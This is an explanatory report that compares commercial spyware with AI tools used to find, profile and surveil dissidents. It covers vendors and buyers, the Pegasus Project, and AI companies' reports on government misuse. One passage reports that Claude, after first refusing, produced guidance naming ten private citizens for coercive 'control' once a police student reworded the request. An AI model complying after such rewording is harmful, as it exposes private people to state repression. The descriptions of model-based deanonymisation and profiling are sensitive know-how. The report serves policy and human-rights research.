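# Commercial spyware as a precedent for AI-enabled targeting of dissidents

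## What commercial spyware and AI targeting tools are

Commercial spyware, also called mercenary spyware, is software that private companies sell, mostly to governments, to secretly take over a phone or computer and copy what is on it. Reports of its use against journalists, opposition leaders and human rights activists became widespread after the Arab Spring of the early 2010s (Korzak, 2026, *The Key Challenges of Governing Commercial Spyware*). AI targeting tools are newer and use artificial intelligence to find, identify, profile or rank people for surveillance or coercion, usually from existing data such as social media posts, photographs and official records. Some governments now use both on their critics. Because spyware has been on sale for longer, researchers know far more about who bought it, what the buyers did with it and what hindered them.

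Ghanem Al-Masarir is a Saudi satirist who moved to England in 2003 and whose YouTube videos criticising the Saudi government have had more than 345 million views. In June 2018 he received three text messages disguised as a newspaper subscription offer, a DHL delivery notice and a news alert, and he clicked on the links. Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, infected both of his iPhones. On 31 August, while he was still under surveillance, two men followed him from a London café and one punched him in the face. In *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, High Court judge Saini (2026) held Saudi Arabia responsible for the hacking and the assault. Al-Masarir's solicitors, Leigh Day (2026), put the damages at £3,025,662.83. Saudi Arabia had stopped taking part in the case by then, so Saini ruled on uncontested evidence, but another judge had reached the same view in 2022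 after Saudi Arabia's lawyers argued against it.

### How spyware gets onto a phone and what it takes

A surveillance tool's vendor is the company that makes and sells it, in this case NSO. The operator is the government agency or other customer that uses it on people. A victim sees neither, and telling one operator from another takes investigation. Bill Marczak of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research laboratory that investigates digital attacks on activists, found 1,091 internet servers that relayed Pegasus traffic. He sorted them into 36 groups, assuming each belonged to one government customer, and named one group KINGDOM. All six of its publicly known targets, including Al-Masarir, were clearly connected to Saudi Arabia, and Marczak knew of no clearly Saudi-linked target of any other Pegasus operator in 2017 or 2018. Saini's finding on the hacking rested largely on this work.

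An operator can get Pegasus onto a phone by tricking the owner into tapping a link, as happened to Al-Masarir. It can also use a zero-click attack, which infects the device without the owner doing anything, so caution is no protection. Either way, the spyware has to get past the phone's defences. The most valuable means of doing so is a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists when someone first exploits it. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a dissident in the United Arab Emirates, received a suspicious text on his iPhone, which led Apple to issue an emergency update. According to Korzak, the update fixed the first zero-day that anyone had caught in use against the iPhone's operating system. Such discoveries cost a spyware vendor money, because once Apple has closed a hole, the vendor has to find or buy another.

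Encryption accounts for part of the demand. Many messaging apps now use end-to-end encryption by default, which scrambles a message on the sender's phone and unscrambles it only on the recipient's. An agency that taps the network can't read the messages, and Korzak reports the view that this has pushed states towards breaking into the devices themselves. The operator of an infected phone can read messages there unscrambled, as the owner does. Pegasus first copies the data stored on the phone, then passes on new data. On the operator's command, it also tracks the phone's location, records calls, takes screenshots, and switches on the microphone or camera. The operator can later remove the software remotely and keep everything it has collected. Saini concluded that Al-Masarir's phones had in effect become "bugging" devices that passed details of his health, finances, family and human rights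 work to a hostile state.

Spyware also exposes people near the infected phone. Carine Kanimba, a Rwandan activist living in the United States and Belgium, learned in 2021 that her phone had Pegasus on it. According to an essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, a forensic examination found that the spyware was probably active while she met European officials, including Belgium's foreign minister, to discuss the release of her father, the imprisoned dissident Paul Rusesabagina.

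### The four steps of an operation against a dissident

Taking over a phone is only part of what a state has to do to silence someone. An operation against a dissident has four steps:

1. finding critics in a population;
2. identifying and profiling them;
3. collecting their private communications;
4. acting against them.

Finding Al-Masarir took no effort because he was famous. In March 2017, a Saudi governor publicly counted him among "foolish criminals" abroad. Finding a critic is much harder when the person has forty followers, posts under a pseudonym, or has only attended one protest, because somebody then has to search through many people who are not yet under suspicion.

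Profiling means compiling a file on a critic, with their real name, address, employer, habits, friends and, above all, relatives still within the state's reach. People have traditionally done this work. In 2017 two men gave Al-Masarir a human rights award in London. One later admitted that the award was a sham and that a representative of the Saudi government was behind it, as a way of meeting him. The same year a Saudi prince told him by telephone that the crown prince had his "file". Much of the material for such files is public. *Submission of the Citizen Lab* (Aljizawi, Anstis and colleagues, 2026) describes governments combing social media for exiles' daily habits, locations and contacts, partly to expose the people the exiles still talk to at home.

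Collection obtains information that a person has not made public. Methods include spyware, phishing (tricking someone into handing over a password), and getting hold of the person's device, for instance by confiscating it.

Action against a target can mean arrest, a beating, a smear campaign or a visit to the target's mother. When a state monitors, intimidates or harms its critics abroad, this is called transnational repression. The term has no official definition. *Transnational Repression*, a brief by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), uses it for what a government does, directly or through others, to discourage, silence or punish people who criticise it or campaign for human rights from abroad. The methods it lists range from assassination to refusing a passport and punishing relatives at home. Sometimes knowing about the surveillance is enough to cause harm. Al-Masarir no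 longer makes videos, and a psychiatrist who examined him concluded that the spyware would probably have brought back his depression even without the assault.

Real operations do not always run in this order. Contacts from one phone supply names for the next search, and a state may threaten somebody it has never hacked. It is also hard to establish in any single case how far collection led to violence. Aljizawi and colleagues conclude from more than 100 interviews with human rights defenders from 24 countries that digital attacks typically prepare the way for physical ones. But the interviews record what targets experienced, and targets rarely learn how their attackers found them. Saini attributed the assault on Al-Masarir to Saudi Arabia because of its motive, an earpiece one of the men wore and the remarks of a supposed bystander, without relying on anything taken from the phones.

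Spyware collects data from a device once an operator has chosen a person and knows which device to attack. AI targeting tools mainly find and profile people before that point, but they also help analyse the collected data, since a single phone can hold years of messages that someone must read. The two technologies remain separate for now. Harrison and Wisniak (2026), in *Automating Repression Beyond Borders*, note that AI is not a fundamental component of Pegasus, though adding it could make such a product more powerful. The two are also separate in law. The White House's *President Biden Signs Executive Order to Prohibit U.S. Government Use of Commercial Spyware* (2023) describes spyware as a tool for getting into devices remotely without the user's knowledge or consent. A rule based on that description would miss a system that only analyses public posts.

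### What a language model adds

Security services used computers to search for critics well before current AI. They usually relied on keyword monitoring, in which software looks for words on a list. This method misses a critic who uses an unlisted nickname for the president, and it flags a loyalist who quotes a banned slogan to condemn it.

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce more of it, and it can draw inferences from what a passage implies. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from earlier research, in which a blogger complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", grumbles that a shop has raised its price for "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The post mentions no city, age or sex, so a keyword search for the blogger's city would miss it, but a model infers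 that the writer is a woman of 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne, a city known for this unusual way of turning.

The same ability lets a model connect an anonymous account with a real person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the summary to a model that could search the web. The model identified 226 of the 338 users (67%) correctly and gave a wrong name for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These users had not hidden their identities, and Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. A careful dissident would be harder still. About one in ten of the names the model gave was wrong,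 so police who worked through such a list would pursue some people who had written none of the posts.

The system that Chen and colleagues built starts from little more than a person's name and affiliation, searches public sources, and assembles a profile in under ten minutes for less than $3, with over 90% of the facts correct. Starting from an affiliation favours people with a professional record online, so these figures may overstate how well the system would profile a farmer or a student.

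Lermen and colleagues stress that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues as a model. But the investigator needs hours and a salary, and probably reads only two or three languages, while a model reads and translates most of the major ones and writes up the result in whatever format a ministry prefers. According to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude, a Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit that once comprised many teams of analysts has shrunk to a single office with an AI assistant. States could always afford to investigate their best-known opponents thoroughly, so the savings matter most for people who were previously too obscure to justify an analyst's time.

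Facial recognition is also AI, and a system that uses it to pick out protesters is an AI targeting tool, though a narrower one. The software converts a face into a set of measurements and looks for the closest match in a database. Harrison and Wisniak point out that one photograph from a demonstration abroad could be enough to expose an exile if a government compares it with its own records. A match gives the state a name but not the person's beliefs or friends, and it depends on the state already having a picture of them. The state can then use a language model to investigate those beliefs and friendships.

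### Why the spyware record is useful

Anyone who writes or assesses rules for AI targeting tools has to forecast which governments will obtain them, how soon and from whom. The history of spyware bears on that forecast. Korzak cites a 2023 British intelligence estimate that more than 80 countries bought spyware over roughly a decade. AI targeting tools might spread faster because they do not depend on a supply of zero-days, but they are of little use to a government that has no data on the people it wants to watch.

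The second task is to judge which measures have constrained the companies that sell such tools. Governments, technology companies and victims have tried export licences, sanctions, limits on government purchases, public disclosure, lawsuits and technical defences against spyware vendors. FinFisher and Hacking Team, two vendors at the centre of the early scandals, went out of business, but other firms took their place, so the closure of a vendor is weak evidence that fewer people had their phones hacked. Korzak also points out that the governments regulating the industry have a conflict of interest because they are its customers.

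A measure that worked against spyware may fail against AI tools because it may have relied on operators' dependence on a vendor. Pegasus operators need a vendor who keeps finding ways into phones, but an operator running a capable language model on its own computers needs much less outside help. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, including a component that writes a dossier on any phone number. The ban had no effect on the platform, which runs on models hosted on the operator's premises.

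## Who sells spyware, who buys it and who is targeted

Because spyware vendors seldom name their customers and governments seldom admit to buying, researchers have reconstructed the trade from hacked company files, court records, company registers, customs data and traces on infected phones. Each kind of evidence covers some companies better than others, so any account of the market is most detailed for the companies that researchers have already investigated.

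### Three generations of vendors

Around 2011 the best-known sellers were European. Gamma, a British-German group, sold FinFisher, and the Italian company Hacking Team sold Remote Control System. Amesys, a French firm, supplied Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with a system that monitored internet traffic on the network without breaking into devices. End-to-end encryption has since made that approach much less useful. *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) reports that Hacking Team's products were in use in 41 countries at its height in 2015. A data breach that year exposed 400 gigabytes of the company's emails, invoices and source code, and much of what researchers know about how vendors do business still comes from those files.

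The next market leaders were Israeli or had Israeli founders, and many of their staff came from the country's military intelligence. NSO Group started in 2010. Eran Shorer and Yaakov Weizman reportedly served in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and worked at NSO before founding a rival, Candiru. Tal Dilian, a former commander of another technical intelligence unit, set up Intellexa, an alliance of companies that sells the Predator spyware. Feldstein and Kot found that governments moved from FinFisher and Hacking Team to these newer suppliers.

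Paragon, also Israeli, is the most recent vendor to become prominent. Its spyware is called Graphite. The American investment firm AE Industrial Partners put money into the company in late 2024. The Italian government has since used Graphite to monitor human rights defenders.

These generations overlap a good deal. Hacking Team still exists under the name Memento Labs. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports that operators used Pegasus that year to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade. Candiru's spyware has turned up on devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera. One operator may also buy from several vendors. The Citizen Lab found that Egyptian operators were running Pegasus and Predator at the same time on the phone of the opposition politician Ayman Nour.

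People move between vendors too. In *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024), which maps the industry, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calculated that the founders of vendors and suppliers had been involved in an average of 2.2 companies each. Former NSO employees helped to found at least two other Israeli vendors, Quadream and Interionet. A small group of people therefore holds some of the knowledge needed to build spyware and can take it to a new firm.

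Other spyware costs much less than these companies' products. Feldstein and Kot describe an Italian firm and a German one that built spyware by repackaging free code from the internet, and a hacking group in Pakistan that lightly modified a free tool and used it against officials and activists. Such tools are much weaker than Pegasus and usually depend on tricking the victim. But because many groups use the same code, investigators struggle to tell who is behind an attack.

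### Two maps of the market

Feldstein and Kot's inventory, published by the Carnegie Endowment, lists documented cases of governments buying and using spyware or digital forensics tools, drawn from the work of journalists and researchers. At least 74 governments bought these tools between 2011 and 2023, up from 65 in the December 2020 edition. Fifty-six of the 74 bought from firms based in or connected to Israel. Feldstein and Kot class 44 of the buyers as autocracies and 30 as democracies.

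The count of 74 governments includes buyers of digital forensics tools as well as spyware, and some may have bought only the former. Forensics tools, such as those of the Israeli company Cellebrite, copy the contents of a phone that the police already hold. Cellebrite alone has sold to at least 23 governments. The inventory also depends on press attention. NSO, FinFisher and Hacking Team appear in it most often, and Feldstein and Kot suspect that reporters' focus on these three has hidden other vendors' sales.

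Intelligence agencies give higher numbers. Britain estimated in 2023 that there were more than 80 buyers, and its National Cyber Security Centre had raised the estimate to about 100 by April 2026, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). It is unclear how much of the increase reflects new buyers rather than better information about old ones.

The Atlantic Council maps spyware vendors and the companies and people connected to them. Its researchers started with the most publicized vendors, then searched company registers for their subsidiaries, investors, suppliers and directors. Each entry required at least two open sources. The 2024 edition listed 435 entities in 42 countries, of which only 49 were vendors. The second edition, *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), raised the total to 561 entities in 46 countries and covers 1992 to 2024.

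Much of that growth comes from better research. Of the 130 new entries, 43 are entities established in 2024, and the rest are older but had not been identified before. Only four of the 130 are vendors, while 55 are individuals and 34 are investors. The number of American investors rose from 11 to 31, which made the United States the largest source of investors in the sample. Graham and colleagues treat the data as a sample, not a full count of the market.

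Israel had eight of the 49 vendors in the 2024 edition of the map but 43.9% of all entities, partly because the project started from the most widely reported companies, which were Israeli. Italy had six vendors and India five. Company registers in Israel, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the British Virgin Islands disclose little or nothing, which gives companies that want to avoid notice an incentive to register there.

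Ownership can be hard to trace even where records exist. Feldstein and Kot cite an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation, which found three companies called Intellexa, in Greece, Ireland and the British Virgin Islands. An Irish holding company owned all three and controlled several other firms, some apparently registered at a vacant lot in Limassol, Cyprus.

Nobody knows what the spyware trade is worth. Feldstein and Kot repeat an estimate of more than $12 billion, but the Atlantic Council traced it to a 2019 newspaper article that gave no source.

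Both maps leave out most AI targeting tools. Feldstein and Kot exclude network monitoring, and the Atlantic Council excludes any product that doesn't gain access to a target's device. A company that sold software for profiling people from their public posts would not appear in either map, even if many governments bought it.

### What intermediaries do

An intermediary connects a vendor with an operator or with the vendor's own suppliers. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a later study from the same project, distinguishes brokers from resellers. A broker typically buys a single component, such as a zero-day, from the researcher who found it and sells it to a government, a vendor or another broker. A reseller sells on a finished product, often under another name and bundled with training and technical support.

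Vendors use intermediaries to reach customers they can't or don't want to sell to directly. In 2017 Quadream set up a reseller, InReach, solely to promote its products outside Israel. Buyers also have reasons to use intermediaries. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, and in 2018 it acquired Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. Roberts and colleagues judge that this purchase would probably not have happened without the chain of sellers. In 2021 Bangladesh made another purchase, from Passitora, a company in the Intellexa group, through Toru Group, a Swiss broker operating from the British Virgin Islands.

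In Mexico, intermediaries hid government purchases of Pegasus from the public. Graham and colleagues identified ten companies that resold it, apparently under misleading contracts that disguised both the product and NSO's role. The companies had operated since at least 2011, but the 2024 edition of the map included none of them. They came to light through leaks, documents released by later Mexican governments, and research into the people who ran them. Similar resellers in countries without leaks or a change of government are probably still unknown.

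Other intermediaries help after the sale. Roberts and colleagues describe firms that set up training centres, supplied data analysis systems and ran front companies to ship Predator. In *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web*, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future used trade data to identify a firm that shipped Intellexa's products to clients, and others in Kazakhstan and the Philippines that appear to have imported them. In the Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* (2026), Marczak and colleagues documented Discover-Tech, a company that helps spyware vendors track and hack devices. They also gave the first public confirmation that targeted advertisements can deliver zero-click spyware.

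Intermediaries also raise prices. Industry participants told Roberts and colleagues that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15%. A zero-day that a researcher sells for $1 million would then cost between $1.33 million and $1.52 million after three resales. This evidence is anecdotal because it comes from anonymous interviews, but a large sale in Poland also included a markup. The Polish reseller MATIC added nearly $1.5 million when it sold Pegasus to the country's anti-corruption bureau, which paid 33.4 million zloty, about $9 million at the time. Roberts and colleagues think such markups keep the best tools away from smaller states and agencies.

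### What a target costs

In 2016 *The New York Times* reported the terms of an NSO commercial proposal. NSO asked for a $500,000 setup fee and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, a total of $1.15 million, or $115,000 per phone. Additional targets were much cheaper, at $150,000 for ten or $800,000 for a hundred. A customer who added a hundred would pay $1.95 million for 110 phones, or about $17,700 each. NSO also charged 17% of the total price every year for maintenance, which would be $331,500 for that customer.

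The setup fee keeps out agencies with small budgets. Once an agency has paid it, hacking a hundred more people costs $8,000 per person, so the agency has little financial reason to stop at its most dangerous suspects. But at that price, hacking every member of a large protest movement is still impractical. The AI systems that Lermen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested cost at most a few dollars per person, roughly two thousand times less, but they produce a name or a profile and cannot access private messages. The NSO proposal is ten years old, and zero-days have become more expensive since, so the gap may be wider today.

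### The Pegasus Project

The largest body of evidence on whom operators choose is a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. Forbidden Stories, a Paris organisation that coordinates investigative journalists, and the human rights group Amnesty International obtained the list and shared it with more than 80 reporters from 17 media organisations, who published their investigation as the Pegasus Project in July 2021. According to Forbidden Stories' *About the Pegasus Project* (2021), NSO's customers in more than 50 countries had selected the numbers since 2016.

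The reporters identified the people behind more than 1,000 of the numbers. Feldstein and Kot count more than 600 politicians and officials, 189 journalists, 85 human rights activists, at least 65 business executives and several members of Arab royal families. At least ten prime ministers, three presidents and a king were on the list.

Amnesty's Security Lab then examined 67 phones on which it suspected attacks. It found successful infections on 23 and signs of attempts on 14, and its tests on the other 30 were inconclusive, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. That makes 37 phones with traces of Pegasus, or 55%, though the inconclusive tests do not rule out attacks on the others. Forbidden Stories puts the rate at 85%, which is possible only if the calculation excludes more than 20 of the phones, presumably ones on which the tests could not have found anything. ThePrint, an Indian news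 site, noted that 34 of the 37 were iPhones, which Amnesty attributed to iPhones keeping more of the records that investigators use to find infections.

These checks show that many people on the list were targets of Pegasus. They provide little evidence of how many of the 50,000 were, because Amnesty tested phones it already had reason to suspect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Israeli company's spyware found on phones worldwide* notes that the project did not disclose who leaked the list or how the reporters authenticated it. A number's presence on the list also does not show that anyone tried to hack the phone.

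NSO said the reporters had misread the data. It said the numbers could have come from lookups in the Home Location Register, a database that mobile networks use to route calls, and that such lookups had no bearing on its customers' targets. A person with direct knowledge of NSO's systems told the reporters that such a lookup was a key step before an attack, because it showed whether a phone was switched on and in a country where the customer could use Pegasus. If that is right, the list records people who interested an operator, only some of whom were then hacked.

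The prices also support this. One client in Morocco selected more than 10,000 numbers in two years. At $8,000 for each additional phone, infecting them all would have cost about $80 million, unless NSO let the client move its licences freely between phones. Selecting a number must have been far cheaper than hacking it. Selection is the stage when officials decide who deserves attention, and it is the stage that AI targeting tools make easier.

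The list is also a poor basis for estimating how much of the targeting was abusive. The reporters identified the people behind about 2% of the numbers, and a cabinet minister or a newspaper editor is easier to identify than a drug trafficker with a prepaid phone. The other 98% may include many criminal suspects.

### The people behind the numbers

Cases confirmed on individual phones are stronger evidence of who is targeted, and many of the victims are journalists who had embarrassed powerful people. OCCRP's *Israeli-Made Spyware Used to Monitor Journalists and Activists Worldwide* (2021) names Szabolcs Panyi, who had exposed spy intrigue and murky arms deals in Hungary, and Sevinj Vaqifqizi, who had filmed vote-rigging in Azerbaijan. Panyi's phone was compromised for seven months in 2019.

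Opposition politicians are another common target, including in democracies. Operators in Greece used Predator against the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis and the journalist Thanasis Koukakis. In Spain, Pegasus or Candiru's spyware targeted or infected more than 65 people connected with Catalan politics and civil society between 2017 and 2020. Feldstein and Kot think the national government was probably the operator. Lawyers are useful targets because their phones contain their clients' confidential information.

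Some people are targeted because of whom they know. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, investigators found Pegasus on the phones of his close associates. In the 2026 Serbian case, the hacked rector, Vladan Đokić, was a prominent supporter of the student protest movement. The Citizen Lab also reported that Apple had sent Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor, a threat notification warning that he appeared to have been targeted with mercenary spyware.

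All of these cases came to light because someone examined a phone or sent a warning. Journalists and activists know laboratories that will examine their phones, while gang members rarely ask for such help. Political targets are therefore overrepresented among known victims, although some political victims certainly remain unknown.

### The vendors' defence

Vendors say in their defence that the public hears more about the abuse of spyware than about its legitimate use. NSO says Pegasus is for collecting data from specific people "suspected to be involved in serious crime and terror", and wrote in its 2021 transparency report that it was "not a mass surveillance technology". The company says it sells only to governments, reviews their human rights records before a sale, investigates credible reports of misuse and cuts off customers who abuse the product. Police do need some way to read the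 messages of a kidnapper who uses an encrypted app, and successful operations normally stay secret. The Atlantic Council's researchers accept that public knowledge is biased towards abuse, but add that few governments have tried to show what legitimate use achieves.

This defence is weak because it relies on the customer's definition of a criminal. Saudi Arabia could describe Al-Masarir as a suspect, and a Saudi governor had publicly called him a criminal. Selling only to governments keeps Pegasus away from gangs and jealous spouses, but it does not protect people threatened by their own government. NSO's vetting did not prevent sales to Azerbaijan, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Several sources told the Pegasus Project that Israeli officials had pushed for the Saudi sale despite NSO's hesitation. NSO's lawyer denied that the company takes government direction about customers.

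Outsiders can't verify NSO's promise to cut off abusers, because the company doesn't publish its customers' names. Roberts and colleagues found no concrete details about customers or supply chains in NSO's 2025 transparency report. NSO has also said that it does not operate Pegasus for its customers and has no access to data on their targets. If so, it would learn of most abuses only when a victim, a journalist or a laboratory reported them. Memento Labs faced the same difficulty in 2025, when its chief executive confirmed that a government customer had been caught using its spyware and blamed the customer for using an outdated version.

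## What AI targeting tools do and who uses them

Spyware leaves traces on a victim's phone that a laboratory can examine. AI targeting tools work mainly on data held elsewhere, so their targets usually have no such traces, and most of the evidence comes from the operators' side. The most detailed reports come from two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which search their users' requests for misuse, ban offending accounts and publish selected cases. The companies can see what an operator asked for but rarely what the operator did with the answer, and they see little of agencies that use other companies' models.

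### Chinese operators and the work of analysts

In September 2026, Anthropic published surveillance cases dating from January to July of that year. In one, an operator whom the company links to the Chinese government used Claude to write dossiers on religious figures across Asia. The targets included Catholic cardinals, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, and a college instructor at an institution affiliated with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Claude translated and summarized sources in several languages and filled in templates with each person's activities, scandals and *zhuashou* ("grab handles"), a Communist Party term for leverage over someone. The operator also collected birth dates, immigration dates and the floor plans of religious buildings.

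All of this is profiling, the second of the four steps, and Anthropic puts the output at thousands of investigations a month. The company also says one office replaced many teams of analysts, but that is harder to assess because it does not explain how it learned the unit's earlier size. The detailed case study describes a single operator doing the work of one team.

A second group of accounts belonged to people linked to city-level police and state security, who ran three operations. A cyber police unit used Claude to monitor online opinion, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. A police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after the student reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The measures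 included stopping people from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive "talks" and watching their movements and communications. Anthropic's description does not make clear whether Claude picked the ten from a larger group or sorted names that the student had supplied.

In the third operation, a state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote up its method as a manual for using AI. It also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. These details help officials prepare to act against the marchers, but Anthropic does not report that anyone did.

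Another operator, probably a contractor with government clients, used Claude to score news articles and social media content by political sensitivity. This pipeline handled 15 to just over 30 foreign news articles a day, which a small team could read without help. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* describes the scoring and the choice of people for "control" as a single process, and Anthropic's summary mentions the two together. But the case studies attribute them to different operators, and neither study shows a model ranking posts and then choosing people from the ranking.

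The operation that used AI for the most steps targeted Uyghurs in Syria. The operator, who did not speak Arabic, extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into structured records and profiles, some of them of people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble or family separation. The operator also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, because only the Chinese authorities could put those relatives under pressure. The operator then tried to recruit informants on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army, using Claude to draft messages in Syrian dialect and translate the replies as they arrived. Many governments would spy on armed units like these, but the operator also planned a campaign against journalists in the Uyghur diaspora.

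### Iran, Mali and private operators

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit used Claude to analyse the links between accounts in 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. This is the clearest published example of AI being used for the first step, finding critics in a larger population. The same unit said it had profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, but that self-reported figure covers all its work, whether or not Claude was involved.

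The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude to write code. Its tools included a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times utility and harvested users' identities from social networks, and software for matching phone numbers to names. Both units fed data into a central system called Arman. A person's file in Arman held their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action".

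The consultant in Mali also used Claude to write the software for Lakana 360, a platform that covers the country's three mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. According to Anthropic, the platform can recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes dossiers. Claude did most of the engineering, so one consultant could build a system of a size that would once have taken a vendor's team of developers.

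Some operators were not governments. A network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization, used Claude to sort people inside Iran by city, occupation, politics and arrest history, and built psychological profiles of dozens of them. A person working alone combined stolen databases into a dark web service where anyone could look up supporters of a particular political movement by name.

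Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper but does not change whom governments target. The groups in these cases are familiar targets. But cheaper profiling could let a state monitor more ordinary members of each group, and the ten people named for "control" were private citizens, as were some of the religious desk's targets. Nobody has published a list of the people these agencies watched before they had AI, so it is unclear from these cases whether AI has widened surveillance in this way.

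### Plans and working tools

OpenAI's reports contain more proposals than finished systems. *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes two proposals. One user wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan platforms including X, Facebook and YouTube for extremist speech and for political, ethnic and religious content. The user said the client was a government. A second user, probably connected to a government entity, wanted a proposal for a model that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected to Uyghurs. Neither user asked ChatGPT to build or run the system, and OpenAI could not confirm that a government body had used either system. The company called its cases a limited snapshot, more consistent with individuals using ChatGPT than with whole institutions adopting it.

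In the February 2026 case, a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", which were already under way. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), these reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere, thousands of fake accounts and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. Most of this activity belongs to the fourth step, acting against critics. Operators circulated a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for the living dissident Jie Lijian, posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident, and filed thousands of reports to get another critic's account restricted.

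CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* stresses that the evidence comes from a single account. Someone writing for superiors also has a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI therefore searched the internet for matching activity and found a rare hashtag the user had mentioned, as well as an account created shortly before the hoax and named after Jie's supposed funeral committee. It could not verify the staffing figures or the offline actions.

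AI's role in this operation is even less certain. In the updates, the user mentioned AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, and wrote that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese open-weight models that anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. OpenAI could not confirm this either. If the updates are accurate, hundreds of people were still doing the work. Judging by the religious affairs desk, a model can replace analysts who read and summarize, but the police operation mostly involved posting, complaining and intimidating. The posting achieved little in one unit, where, by the user's own figures, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments.

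OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes another two clusters of accounts, which mainly produced propaganda. It also includes one request for a surveillance tool. Users whose vocabulary suggested ties to China's public security system asked ChatGPT for a concept for software that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it.

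In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it connects to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean vendor. The account was being used to build a platform, then at the pilot stage, for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. Claude received about 25 posts at a time and returned each author's likely location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. Anthropic found no sign that the later stages of S2T's surveillance chain had been used on real targets. In 2023 Forbidden Stories had described a similar S2T product, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files.

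| Tool | Operator or intended client | Steps AI served or would serve | Stage documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur travel-warning model | Chinese government body, unconfirmed | Finding | Written proposal |
| Social media "probe" | Chinese government client, unconfirmed | Finding | Project plans and promotional material |
| Monitoring system for "key persons" | Users apparently tied to Chinese public security | Finding | Request for a concept |
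| S2T platform | Probably Arabic-speaking clients in the Gulf | Finding, profiling | Pilot |
| Religious affairs dossiers | Operator linked to the Chinese government | Profiling | In regular use |
| Analysis of 155,216 tweets | Iranian security unit | Finding | Produced 39 accounts to monitor |
| Lakana 360 | Mali's state intelligence service | Finding, profiling, collection | Deployed |

### Products on sale

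The laboratories' reports cover breaches of a company's rules, so they leave out agencies that buy surveillance products openly, such as American and European police forces. Read alone, the reports make AI targeting look like a Chinese and Iranian practice. Most of the evidence about the American and European forces comes from contracts, leaks and freedom of information requests.

Tangles and Webloc are two of the best-documented products. Cobwebs Technologies, an Israeli company founded in 2015, developed both, and the American firm Penlink has sold them since the two companies merged in 2023. According to the Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), Tangles lets an investigator start from a name, phone number, username or photograph, find the person's accounts, and examine their posts, contacts, interests and attendance at events. It can also send alerts about a person and identify groups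 from shared friends or workplaces.

Webloc, an add-on, shows where phones have been. Its data comes from ordinary apps and the advertising industry, which attach an identifier to each phone. Documents from 2021 to 2023 describe records from up to 500 million devices, updated every four to 24 hours and going back up to three years. The 500 million figure comes from a reseller's proposal to the police in El Salvador and may be a sales claim. A customer can list the devices that were in a chosen area, and the places where a phone spends its days and nights can reveal its owner's workplace and home. In 2021 profiles also included age, sex and advertising categories. Penlink told the Citizen Lab that Webloc now contains only location data tied to device identifiers, from people who consented to share it. The researchers could not verify this.

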